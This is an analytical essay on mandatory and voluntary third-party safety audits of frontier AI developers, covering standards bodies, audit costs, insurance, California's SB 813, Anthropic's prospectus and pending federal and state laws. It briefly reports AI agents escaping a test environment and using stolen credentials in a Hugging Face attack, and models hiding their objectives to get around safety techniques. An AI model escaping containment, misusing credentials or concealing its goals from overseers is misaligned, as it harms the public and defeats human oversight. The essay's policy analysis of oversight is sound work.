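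A certificate can still save a frontier auditor some work. It is evidence that somebody is responsible for each risk and that the company reviews its decisions, which would help the auditor assess internal controls, as Illinois requires.

### Who is trying to build the profession?

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a US nonprofit that Brundage co-founded in 2025 to develop standards for frontier audits and persuade companies and governments to adopt them. It wants auditors to examine organisations rather than single models. *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026) makes the same case. At its launch in January 2026, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought to fund 14 staff over two years.

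AVERI plans some pilot audits but does not intend to become a commercial auditor, so it has less reason to write standards that suit one firm's business. Its donors include AIUC, which sells certification, and current and former employees of AI developers, though no single donor provides most of its money. Several developers have also offered it free use of their models. These ties would make AVERI an awkward choice to enforce standards, though it can still draft them.

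In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage calls AEF-1 an early "bronze standard", although AVERI staff helped write it. He wants a more detailed "gold standard" that would settle practical questions, such as when auditors should see information about training and whether they should use the company's laptops.

In 2024 the British government estimated that 524 companies in the UK sold some form of AI assurance and that 84 of them specialised in it. Most of that market concerns ordinary business uses, so these figures are consistent with the shortage of frontier specialists. In September 2025 the government published a roadmap for making assurance a recognised profession. The government planned for a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and describe the skills assessors need, as a basis for certifying individuals later. It also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

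A professional certificate would help a developer or regulator recognise a competent auditor, but they could not tell from a general qualification whether someone can judge a test for biological weapons. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic qualification with separate endorsements for subjects such as biosecurity and alignment, which fits frontier audits better.

### Should lawmakers wait for standards?

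The argument for waiting to require audits is that a legal deadline forces companies to buy whatever audits are available. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing AI systems built from several components, found more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities. Over 66% of the audits were only concepts or proposals, and more than half the documents did not specify who the auditor should be. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found little consensus on what outside assessors should cover or how companies should act on the results.

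Brundage fears that unrealistic deadlines would produce "zillions of low-grade audits". Careful firms could also suffer from competition with cheaper ones that do less. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that the White House accord needs rules to prevent such undercutting.

The argument for requiring audits before standards are ready is that the standards may not arrive otherwise. In US accounting, compulsory audits came first and detailed rules followed. The EU tied its rules for high-risk AI systems to standards, and when the standards were late, it gave companies another 16 months before most of those rules applied. Anyone who helps write a standard they would rather not follow has a reason to work slowly. Audit firms also have little reason to train people for audits that nobody has to buy.

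Whether standards should come before mandatory audits depends on the type of audit. Lawmakers can require compliance audits now, because developers have already written the criteria. Requiring developers to pass an adequacy audit would be premature, because auditors would have to invent the pass mark. Auditors could instead publish their methods and reasoning, which would give standards writers real cases to work from.

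Illinois has roughly followed this order. Brundage and colleagues want public reports, at least quarterly, on how many audits the field can carry out and how good those audits are. Lawmakers could use the reports to decide when to extend the rules.

### What would audits cost smaller developers?

AVERI's budget is about $460,000 per employee per year, including overheads. At that rate, the six person-years in the estimate above would cost about $2.8 million. This is more than the roughly $1 million that Brundage and colleagues give as the starting price of a moderately thorough audit, but less than 0.6% of annual revenue for a developer just above Illinois's $500 million threshold.

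The FRONTIER Act would reach companies with much less revenue, but only if they spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. For a covered developer that earned $51 million over those years, a $2.8 million audit would cost about 16% of a year's revenue and less than 1% of average yearly spending.

Neither law would require an audit from a startup that builds a product on someone else's model. Desai worries that expensive assurance could shut such companies out if it became the norm across the market. Even a $300,000 audit would cost 6% of revenue for a startup that brings in $5 million. A short check of the product's security and behavior would make more sense, because the startup cannot inspect the model's training.

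### Could AI do part of the audit?

AI could do much of the reading in an audit. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a developer gives its auditor a million documents, 50 of which matter. At three minutes each, people would need 50,000 hours to read them all. An AI tool that finds 90% of the important documents and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would leave about 10,000 to read, which would take around 500 hours. A saving like this could make a broad audit practical for a small team.

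The tool would also miss five of the 50 documents, and one of those five might contain the warning that a manager ignored. The auditor could estimate the tool's error rate by planting documents with known problems and reading a random sample of those it rejected.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive for the auditor to see. This is riskier, because the auditor cannot check the summary against the original. If the developer supplied the model that wrote it, the auditor would be relying on the company under review for an accurate summary.

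Sean McGregor of AVERI helped develop BenchRisk, a tool that rates the quality of benchmarks, the standard sets of questions developers use to measure their models. Auditors could apply it to a company's private benchmarks and publish a judgement of their quality without revealing the questions. They would still have to decide whether a good score on those benchmarks made the model safe enough to release.

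## Would insurers, investors and customers demand audits without a law?

Private demand would probably lead to audits of many AI products, but few deep audits of the companies that develop frontier models. Insurers, customers and investors can ask for an audit before they put money at risk. This pressure may have worked in accounting, where most US companies in one large study already had an auditor before federal law required one. But those audits dealt with losses that investors themselves would suffer, while much of the harm from a frontier model could fall on people who have no contract with its developer.

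### How could an insurer create demand for audits?

Suppose an insurer sells $10 million policies to companies that run AI agents. Half have good safeguards and a 2% chance each year of a claim for the full amount, while the other half have poor safeguards and a 6% chance. If the insurer can't tell the two groups apart, it has to charge everyone at least the average expected claim, which is 4% of $10 million, or $400,000.

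Now suppose a $50,000 audit can distinguish careful companies from risky ones. The insurer can offer a careful company the same policy for $200,000, so the company saves $150,000 even after it pays for the audit. Once the careful companies have all passed the audit, the insurer knows that the others are risky and charges them $600,000. A risky company could then save $350,000 a year by fixing its safeguards and passing the audit. These numbers are invented and leave out the insurer's own costs, but they show how audits could spread without a law.

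The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports Miles Brundage's prediction that insurers could demand audits from AI developers and from businesses that rely heavily on AI. "Insurance moves fast," he said. One of the donors to his institute is AIUC, which sells insurance for AI agents.

The method works only if the audit separates the 2% companies from the 6% ones. For catastrophic risks, insurers have no trusted outside source for this information, as Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*. They want Congress to create licensed verifiers first, and expect an insurance market to follow. Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes such verifiers, but I find this order more plausible than Brundage's for the worst risks, because no insurer has records of past claims for pandemics that began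 with help from an AI model.

### What have insurers done so far?

Many insurers have started to exclude AI from their policies instead of checking it. The data company Verisk has a subsidiary that writes standard policy wording for US insurers. In January 2026, the subsidiary introduced generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, which pay when a business injures other people or damages their property. According to the law firm Fenwick, one exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising from generative AI. The definition of generative AI in Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* is broad enough to include any frontier model.

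In July, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes told Insurance Journal (2026) that more and more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions. But according to Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI in September, so a business may not learn whether it has cover until it makes a claim. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects the new wording to cause arguments too. For example, if an employee uses a chatbot to draft a safety manual and a reader gets hurt, the insurer and the business could disagree about whether the injury arose from AI.

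An insurer that excludes AI from its policies has no reason to ask for an audit. But exclusions could create demand for audits later, if businesses want to buy back the cover they have lost. Fenwick compares AI with cyberattacks, which insurers first ignored, then excluded, and finally covered in separate policies. An insurer selling separate AI cover would need evidence about the risk.

That market is still small. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells such evidence to insurers, says most companies haven't bought a policy specifically for AI, and insurers are removing AI from their policies faster than they are adding it. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) also reports her claim that standard cybersecurity controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. If she is right, insurers can't simply reuse the checks they make before selling a cyber policy. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat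 from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS proposes four government interventions to build up the market, which suggests he doesn't expect insurers to build it quickly by themselves.

AIUC, which also sets the tests for the agents it insures, comes closest to the process in the example, but only for products.

### What would a business customer ask for?

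Suppose a bank wants to let a model handle its customers' accounts:

1. The bank's staff list what could go wrong, such as a leak of account data.
2. The bank refuses to sign a contract until it sees an independent report on the developer's controls.
3. The developer hires an auditor and shows the same report to every other bank that asks.
4. Rival developers lose sales until they get a report too.

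Businesses are already free to seek independent tests of AI, as the trade publication CIO Dive noted in September. A large customer, such as a bank, could probably insist on them, because developers compete for its business. But the bank would want tests of the risks to itself. It has little reason to pay for a check of whether the model could help a stranger make a virus, or whether the developer's internal models have evaded their monitors.

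A customer may also prefer a promise of compensation to an audit. Anthropic has disclosed that it has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). A customer with such a promise has less need to inspect the product, as long as the developer can pay. Anthropic also warned that customers might demand extra contractual protections, but this warning concerned its dispute with the Pentagon, not the safety of its models.

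### What did Anthropic's investors get?

An investor could refuse to buy shares in a company that hasn't had a safety audit, because a disaster might destroy the company's value. If a good report raised the share price, the gain would cover the cost of the audit.

Anthropic's share offering was a good opportunity for investors to ask for an audit. The company filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026, and about 94 of the roughly 300 pages covered risks, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). It told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline as a result. Investors bought the shares in November, although these frank admissions were not audit findings and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement*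 (2026) carried a notice that no regulator had "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

Investors may not have wanted much more safety testing. Anthropic warned that it might delay or cancel a release if a model needed further tests, and that this could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). An investor who plans to sell within a year could reasonably see a strict auditor as a threat to profits. Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company would host embedded evaluators unilaterally but accept other restraints only if the whole industry did.

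In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst describes rogue AI as an operational risk that could harm investors through legal liability and tighter regulation. If so, investors' interest in audits depends partly on the law, because they have less to fear from a dangerous model if courts and regulators are unlikely to make the company pay for the damage. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else, but a prospectus is meant to describe risks to investors.

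Outside shareholders also can't outvote the people who run Anthropic. A single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects a majority of the board. The trust could press for an audit, but ordinary shareholders who want one can complain or sell their shares.

### Should an audit protect a developer from lawsuits?

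Lawmakers could encourage voluntary audits by offering legal protection in return. California's SB 813 proposed this in 2025, but the bill now mainly sets out who can become a state-approved verifier.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the original proposal, under which the state's attorney general would designate private certifiers. Each certifier would write its own plan for judging AI models and applications, which the attorney general could not modify. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would give the developer, and any company that used the product, a complete defence in court, except against claims of intentional misconduct.

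#### The fear of immunity

The committee's staff gave the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars. The company notices serious safety problems but sends the cars out anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not successfully sue the company or the developer. The staff also feared that companies would avoid looking for faults in certified products, because a company that knew of a danger would be easier to accuse of intentional harm. Certifiers competing for clients might also lower their standards.

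A coalition of advocacy groups pointed out that the protection would last even while the state was trying to remove a bad certifier. Critics were also wary of the bill's sponsor, Fathom, which told the committee that it was one of only a handful of organisations likely to qualify as certifiers.

Supporters, including a group of academics and civil society experts, replied that independent experts could keep the standards up to date, and that the promise of legal clarity would encourage companies to meet them. A certified developer would also have to show "heightened care", more than the ordinary care the law already requires.

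This is a serious argument, since the promise of legal protection might persuade a developer to accept a strict audit when it would otherwise have none. But a complete defence goes too far, because it would leave the developer with little financial reason to fix a danger that the certifier had missed. California's consumer lawyers had a better answer. They said a company can already show a court that it followed good safety standards, and the court can decide how much that proves.

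#### What became of the offer?

Lawmakers weakened the protection in stages.

| Version of SB 813 | Who would choose the certifiers | Effect of a certificate or audit in court |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The attorney general | A complete defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | The attorney general | The court presumes that the developer took reasonable care, unless evidence shows otherwise |
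| January 2026 | A new state commission | No special protection |
| September 2026, as signed | The Government Operations Agency | Relevant evidence, but not conclusive |

The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) summarises the May version, which would still have helped developers because the injured person would have had to produce evidence to overcome the presumption. Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the presumption had been removed by January. The technology trade group TechNet then objected that the bill lacked "clear incentives", according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). TechNet had also opposed the earlier version, so restoring the presumption might not have won its support.

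The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), keeps audits voluntary and gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for choosing verifiers. If an AI system harms someone, a court can consider that an audit took place under a recognised standard, but the audit does not settle the case. The consumer lawyers said courts could already do much the same, so the law gives developers little new reason to volunteer. A cautious company lawyer might advise against an audit, in case it finds a fault that the company is slow to fix and a victim later uses the report in court.

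### Who would pay for a $50 billion loss?

An insurer caps its payouts. Suppose a developer's policy has a $1 billion cap, and its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $50 billion loss. The insurer would pay 2% of that loss. Suppose also that a thorough audit would lead the developer to fix enough problems to halve the chance.

| | Expected cost a year without the audit | Expected cost a year with the audit | Saving |
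|---|---|---|---|
| To the insurer | $1 million | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| To everyone, including the insurer | $50 million | $25 million | $25 million |

The insurer could therefore offer a discount of at most $500,000 for passing the audit. That might pay for the lightest of the four AI Assurance Levels, but the top two could cost several million dollars a year. A $3 million audit would cost more than it saved the insurer, even though its benefits to society would far exceed its price. If the policy excluded AI disasters, no audit would save the insurer anything.

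An insurer would pay all of a $200 million loss but only part of a far larger one, so it would have a much better reason to prevent the smaller loss. Insurers are therefore more likely to demand checks for data leaks and faulty agents than checks on whether a model helps people make biological weapons.

A court could make the developer pay the other $49 billion. A company rich enough to pay therefore has its own financial reason to want a thorough audit, and Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand. But the victims would have to prove that the model contributed to the disaster and that the developer was legally responsible, which could be very hard after a pandemic. A smaller developer would go bankrupt before it had paid them all, and some disasters would cost far more than $50 billion.

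Anthropic warned in its prospectus that there might be no single insurer with enough capacity to cover the worst cases, and that "the insurance industry in the aggregate" might not have enough either. According to Sellers, Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

Insurers may still take an interest in frontier models because so many of their clients use the same few. If one insurer had sold $20 million policies to 200 companies that all relied on one model, a single fault could cost it $4 billion. The insurer could demand an audit of the model's developer, but it would be cheaper to exclude AI from all 200 policies.

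## What could bring compulsory audits forward, or stop them?

Private buyers have little reason to pay for audits of catastrophic risk, so these audits will probably become routine only where a law requires them. Illinois has such a law. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, and several of them want a federal law, but President Trump prefers voluntary commitments and can veto their bills until January 2029. An accident much worse than those of 2026 could change his position before then.

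### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, reported an attack by an unknown party. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026), OpenAI admitted within a week that the attackers were its own AI agents, which had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials. Anthropic and Meta also acknowledged that their agents had reached the open internet and acted dangerously there.

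Politicians of both parties responded by pushing for federal action. In July, lawmakers introduced a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", as Law360 reported in *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. On 16 September, seven Democrats and three Republicans in the House urged their leaders to respond to "these warning shots before true catastrophes occur", according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). A week later, 26 attorneys general asked Congress for federal oversight of safety testing.

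The incident changed what people said more than the law. Illinois had enacted its audit requirement ten days before Hugging Face reported the attack, and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act had already spent weeks revising their June draft. In late September, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterm elections dealt with electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

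Trump responded with the White House accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as making self-regulation Washington's official answer to the safety failures. An accident can therefore also delay a law if it leads to a voluntary agreement that makes the problem look solved.

An accident more harmful than the Hugging Face attack might bring compulsory audits forward. Congress created a body to inspect company auditors eight months after Enron's bankruptcy, which had cost many people their savings. The Hugging Face attack did no comparable damage to the public.

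### What do the developers want?

OpenAI's position has changed a great deal in 18 months:

- **March 2025:** It proposed that companies which volunteered for federal review should be exempt from state rules on frontier model security. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, said the exemption would be part of the incentive to take part (Insurance Journal (2025) reported the plan).
- **August 2025:** In a letter to California's governor, OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety.
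- **April 2026:** It supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, to limit lawsuits over disasters caused by AI.
- **By May 2026:** It had endorsed the Illinois audit bill, as had Anthropic, according to Zimmermann (2026), in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*.
- **September 2026:** It called for mandatory national safety rules and backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, including independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the company's first support for a federal mandate of this kind.

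Throughout this period, OpenAI wanted a single set of national rules. It now hopes to achieve this through what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws that Congress can later adopt. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* lists independent audits among the essential elements and warns that additions could cause "policy creep". In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) promised to keep supporting state bills until Congress acts.

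Some of OpenAI's lobbying fits this position better than the rest. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports that the company backed two California laws on outside assessors in September, and said it had reconsidered some bills because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. Its support for SB 3444 is harder to reconcile with wanting strong accountability. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) explains that the bill would have protected a developer from liability even if its model contributed to 100 deaths, as long as the developer had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. If both Illinois bills had become law, a careless developer would have faced audits, with fairly small fines, but much less risk of a ruinous lawsuit. OpenAI also supports only "parts" of the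 FRONTIER Act, which leaves it free to oppose others, such as the government's power to suspend a model.

Anthropic has been more consistent. It endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025 and said it preferred federal rules but did not want to wait indefinitely for them, according to CX Today's *OpenAI’s Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy and Govern AI*. Dario Amodei signed the White House accord but told reporters it was only "a start". But Anthropic raised concerns that led Illinois lawmakers to amend their audit bill, so its endorsement of SB 53 doesn't mean it would accept every audit law.

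Google, Meta and xAI also signed the accord, which commits them to hire an auditor but not to support a law requiring one. Google has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which promises outside evaluation, while Meta refused to sign it in 2025. xAI sued to block Colorado's AI Act, a 2024 law on uses such as hiring, and seems the most likely of the accord's signatories to challenge a state audit law.

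### Congress and the president

In November 2025 Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI (Washington Legal Foundation [WLF], 2026). He wants a light standard. The White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The accord mentions future "laws or regulations", but Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the accord as an achievement in itself and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

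The June draft of the federal bill drew opposition mainly because it would have preempted state laws on the development of AI models for three years. More than 200 state legislators, almost evenly split between the parties, wrote to Congress asking it to remove that provision, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Industry and labour groups also opposed the draft.

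The sponsors narrowed the preemption clause before they introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. This won over Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the draft, according to a statement published by Capitol Releases. But the House didn't vote on the bill. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Unless Congress passes the FRONTIER Act in the next few weeks, it will lapse on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

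#### After the midterms

Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) report in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats won enough seats in November to control both the House and the Senate from January. They expect the patchwork of state laws to continue but think the election could lead to a federal standard.

House Democrats have at least two possible starting points. One is the new summary Trahan published on 19 November, which calls for "floor preemption", under which state laws would survive if they were more protective than the federal one. Another is the party's own AI framework, which Axios thought in June that Democrats were likely to use instead of her deal with Republicans. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell is in line to chair the Commerce Committee. Her October plan calls for mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing, according to Stiffler's *Sen. Maria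 Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (2026). Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) emphasises the government's role in the testing, so a Senate bill might rely less on private auditors than the FRONTIER Act does.

Londoño (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any of these bills would have to survive Trump's veto. To override a veto, supporters would need two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. That would require the support of many Republicans.

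Floor preemption, which would let stronger state laws survive, makes this harder. The White House and much of the industry want a federal law chiefly because it would replace state laws. Keeping the stronger state laws would give Democrats and state officials more reason to support the bill, but Trump less reason to sign it. A compromise might preempt state audit laws only where the federal audits were at least as demanding, or only for a few years.

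Congress could also attach audits to a bill the president needs, such as the yearly defence bill. Republican leaders tried to add a block on state AI laws to that bill in late 2025, then gave up after objections from both parties. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* quotes the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, as saying that "both sides are kind of dug in".

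### Who could cancel the Illinois audits?

Opponents have until 1 January 2028 to stop the Illinois audit duty before it starts. None of their options has affected it so far.

| Route | Position in early December 2026 | Could it stop the audits before 2028? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal law | Text exists, but the bill is about to lapse | Yes, if Congress and the president agree on preemption |
| Executive order | In force since December 2025 | Not directly |
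| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy | Proposed in July 2026 | Probably not without a court's support |
| Lawsuit | No court has ruled on the administration's arguments | Yes, if a judge suspended the duty |
| Repeal or delay by Illinois | Lawmakers passed the act almost unanimously | Yes, but they seem unlikely to want to |

Congress has the most advanced plan. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas, including third-party auditing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). If this ban took effect before the federal system was ready, developers might face no compulsory audits for a while. One supporter, quoted by Capitol Releases, asked the sponsors to keep state laws in force until their replacements are ready.

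Floor preemption might save the Illinois audits, but it would be hard to apply. The FRONTIER Act is stronger than the Illinois act for the largest developers, but only the Illinois act would require audits of some companies that spend less on AI. If Congress doesn't specify whether to compare the two laws as a whole or company by company, judges may have to decide.

#### Orders, policies and lawsuits

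In an executive order of 11 December 2025, Trump told the attorney general to create a team solely to challenge states' AI laws in court. States whose AI rules are too "onerous" can also lose some federal broadband money under the order, according to Broadband Breakfast. The order cannot repeal a state law by itself. According to AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, there was no sign by mid-June that the administration had withheld money from any state.

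In July the FTC, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a policy statement in which it argues that federal law already overrides a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. Even if the FTC is right about Colorado, its argument seems a poor fit for Illinois, where auditors would check whether a company keeps its own safety promises.

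A lawsuit is the most serious of the administration's options. The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's act, and in May the state replaced it with a weaker law before any court had ruled. Colorado's lawmakers may have had other reasons, but this suggests that a lawsuit can succeed without a judgment. A challenger could argue that Illinois is regulating business in other states or forcing companies to publish things. The Justice Department could sue without help from OpenAI or Anthropic, although their endorsements would make it harder to argue that the audits are an impossible burden.

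Illinois politicians seem unlikely to back down as Colorado's did. When Governor Pritzker signed the act, he said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but that many of them were "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

### The case against compulsory audits

Opponents' most practical objection is that a developer might have to pay for several audits. By 2029 it could need a registered auditor for some work in California, an accredited verifier in New York if that state's bills pass, and a separate report for Illinois. Londoño argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026) that experience with other digital technologies has shown a patchwork to be "costly, confusing, and self-defeating".

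This is a good argument for one national audit, or for states to accept each other's audits, but a weak one for requiring none. A broad audit might cost about $2.8 million, which a developer above the Illinois threshold can afford. Illinois already lets a developer comply with an equivalent federal law instead of the state's, as long as the federal law requires suitable audits.

A second worry is that audits would protect large companies from competition. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* argues that OpenAI's proposed rules cover things a rich laboratory already does, while a smaller rival would "have to build a department" to comply. The revenue and spending thresholds address most of this worry because they exempt ordinary startups. The largest companies could still shape the standards to suit themselves, but publishing the audit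 criteria would make that harder.

Audits would also give more people access to valuable secrets, and METR's two security near-misses in 2026 showed that this is a real risk. Developers can reduce it by making auditors read sensitive material on company premises. Auditors may improve security overall if they find weaknesses in how a company protects its model weights.

Finally, opponents fear that audits would help China overtake the US. Trump argues that state rules are too risky in a race for AI superiority, and in its 2025 letter OpenAI compared such rules to state regulation of transistors during the Space Race. If the two countries' models are only months apart, a delay of a few months could matter.

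A yearly compliance audit need not delay a model's release, because the auditor checks what the company has already done and has no power to stop it from releasing a model. The audit would take a few people's time at a company with thousands of employees. Delay is a stronger objection to the FRONTIER Act's adequacy assessments and emergency orders, which could lead a company to hold back a model. But a Chinese company that stole an American model's weights could catch up immediately, so checking security might protect the American lead. China also requires its own companies to complete an assessment before they release many AI services, although the assessment deals mostly with content.

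### A calendar to 2030

The conditional federal dates below are based on two optimistic assumptions: that Congress passes the FRONTIER Act's July text on 1 July 2027, and that officials license the first verifier a year later.

| Date | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Six companies are due to have hired outside auditors | Voluntary |
| December 2026 or January 2027 | The European Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic | Conditional |
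| 1 January 2027 | Large developers start to file yearly statements in Illinois | Fixed by law |
| 3 January 2027 | The current Congress ends, and bills it has not passed lapse | Fixed by law |
| 31 January 2027 | The six companies are due to have basic standards for their safety controls | Voluntary |
| 2 August 2027 | General-purpose models sold in the EU before August 2025 must comply with the AI Act | Fixed by law |
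| 2 December 2027 | EU rules start for high-risk uses such as hiring | Fixed by law |
| 28 December 2027 | Federal rules on frameworks and verifiers fall due | Conditional on the FRONTIER Act |
| 1 January 2028 | The Illinois audit duty starts, and California's criteria for choosing verifiers fall due | Fixed by law |
| 1 July 2028 | New York's rules for accrediting verifiers fall due | Conditional on new bills with the same dates |
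| 2 August 2028 | EU rules start for high-risk AI in products | Fixed by law |
| Late 2028 or 2029 | The first informative Illinois audit reports appear | Conditional on the law surviving |
| 1 January 2029 | Only registered auditors may carry out covered AI audits in California | Fixed by law |
| 20 January 2029 | Trump's term ends | Fixed by law |
| 1 July 2029 | The largest developers must have a federally licensed verifier | Conditional on the FRONTIER Act |
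| 1 January 2030 | The Illinois audit duty enters its third year, and the first federal adequacy reports are due around this time | Illinois fixed by law, federal reports conditional |
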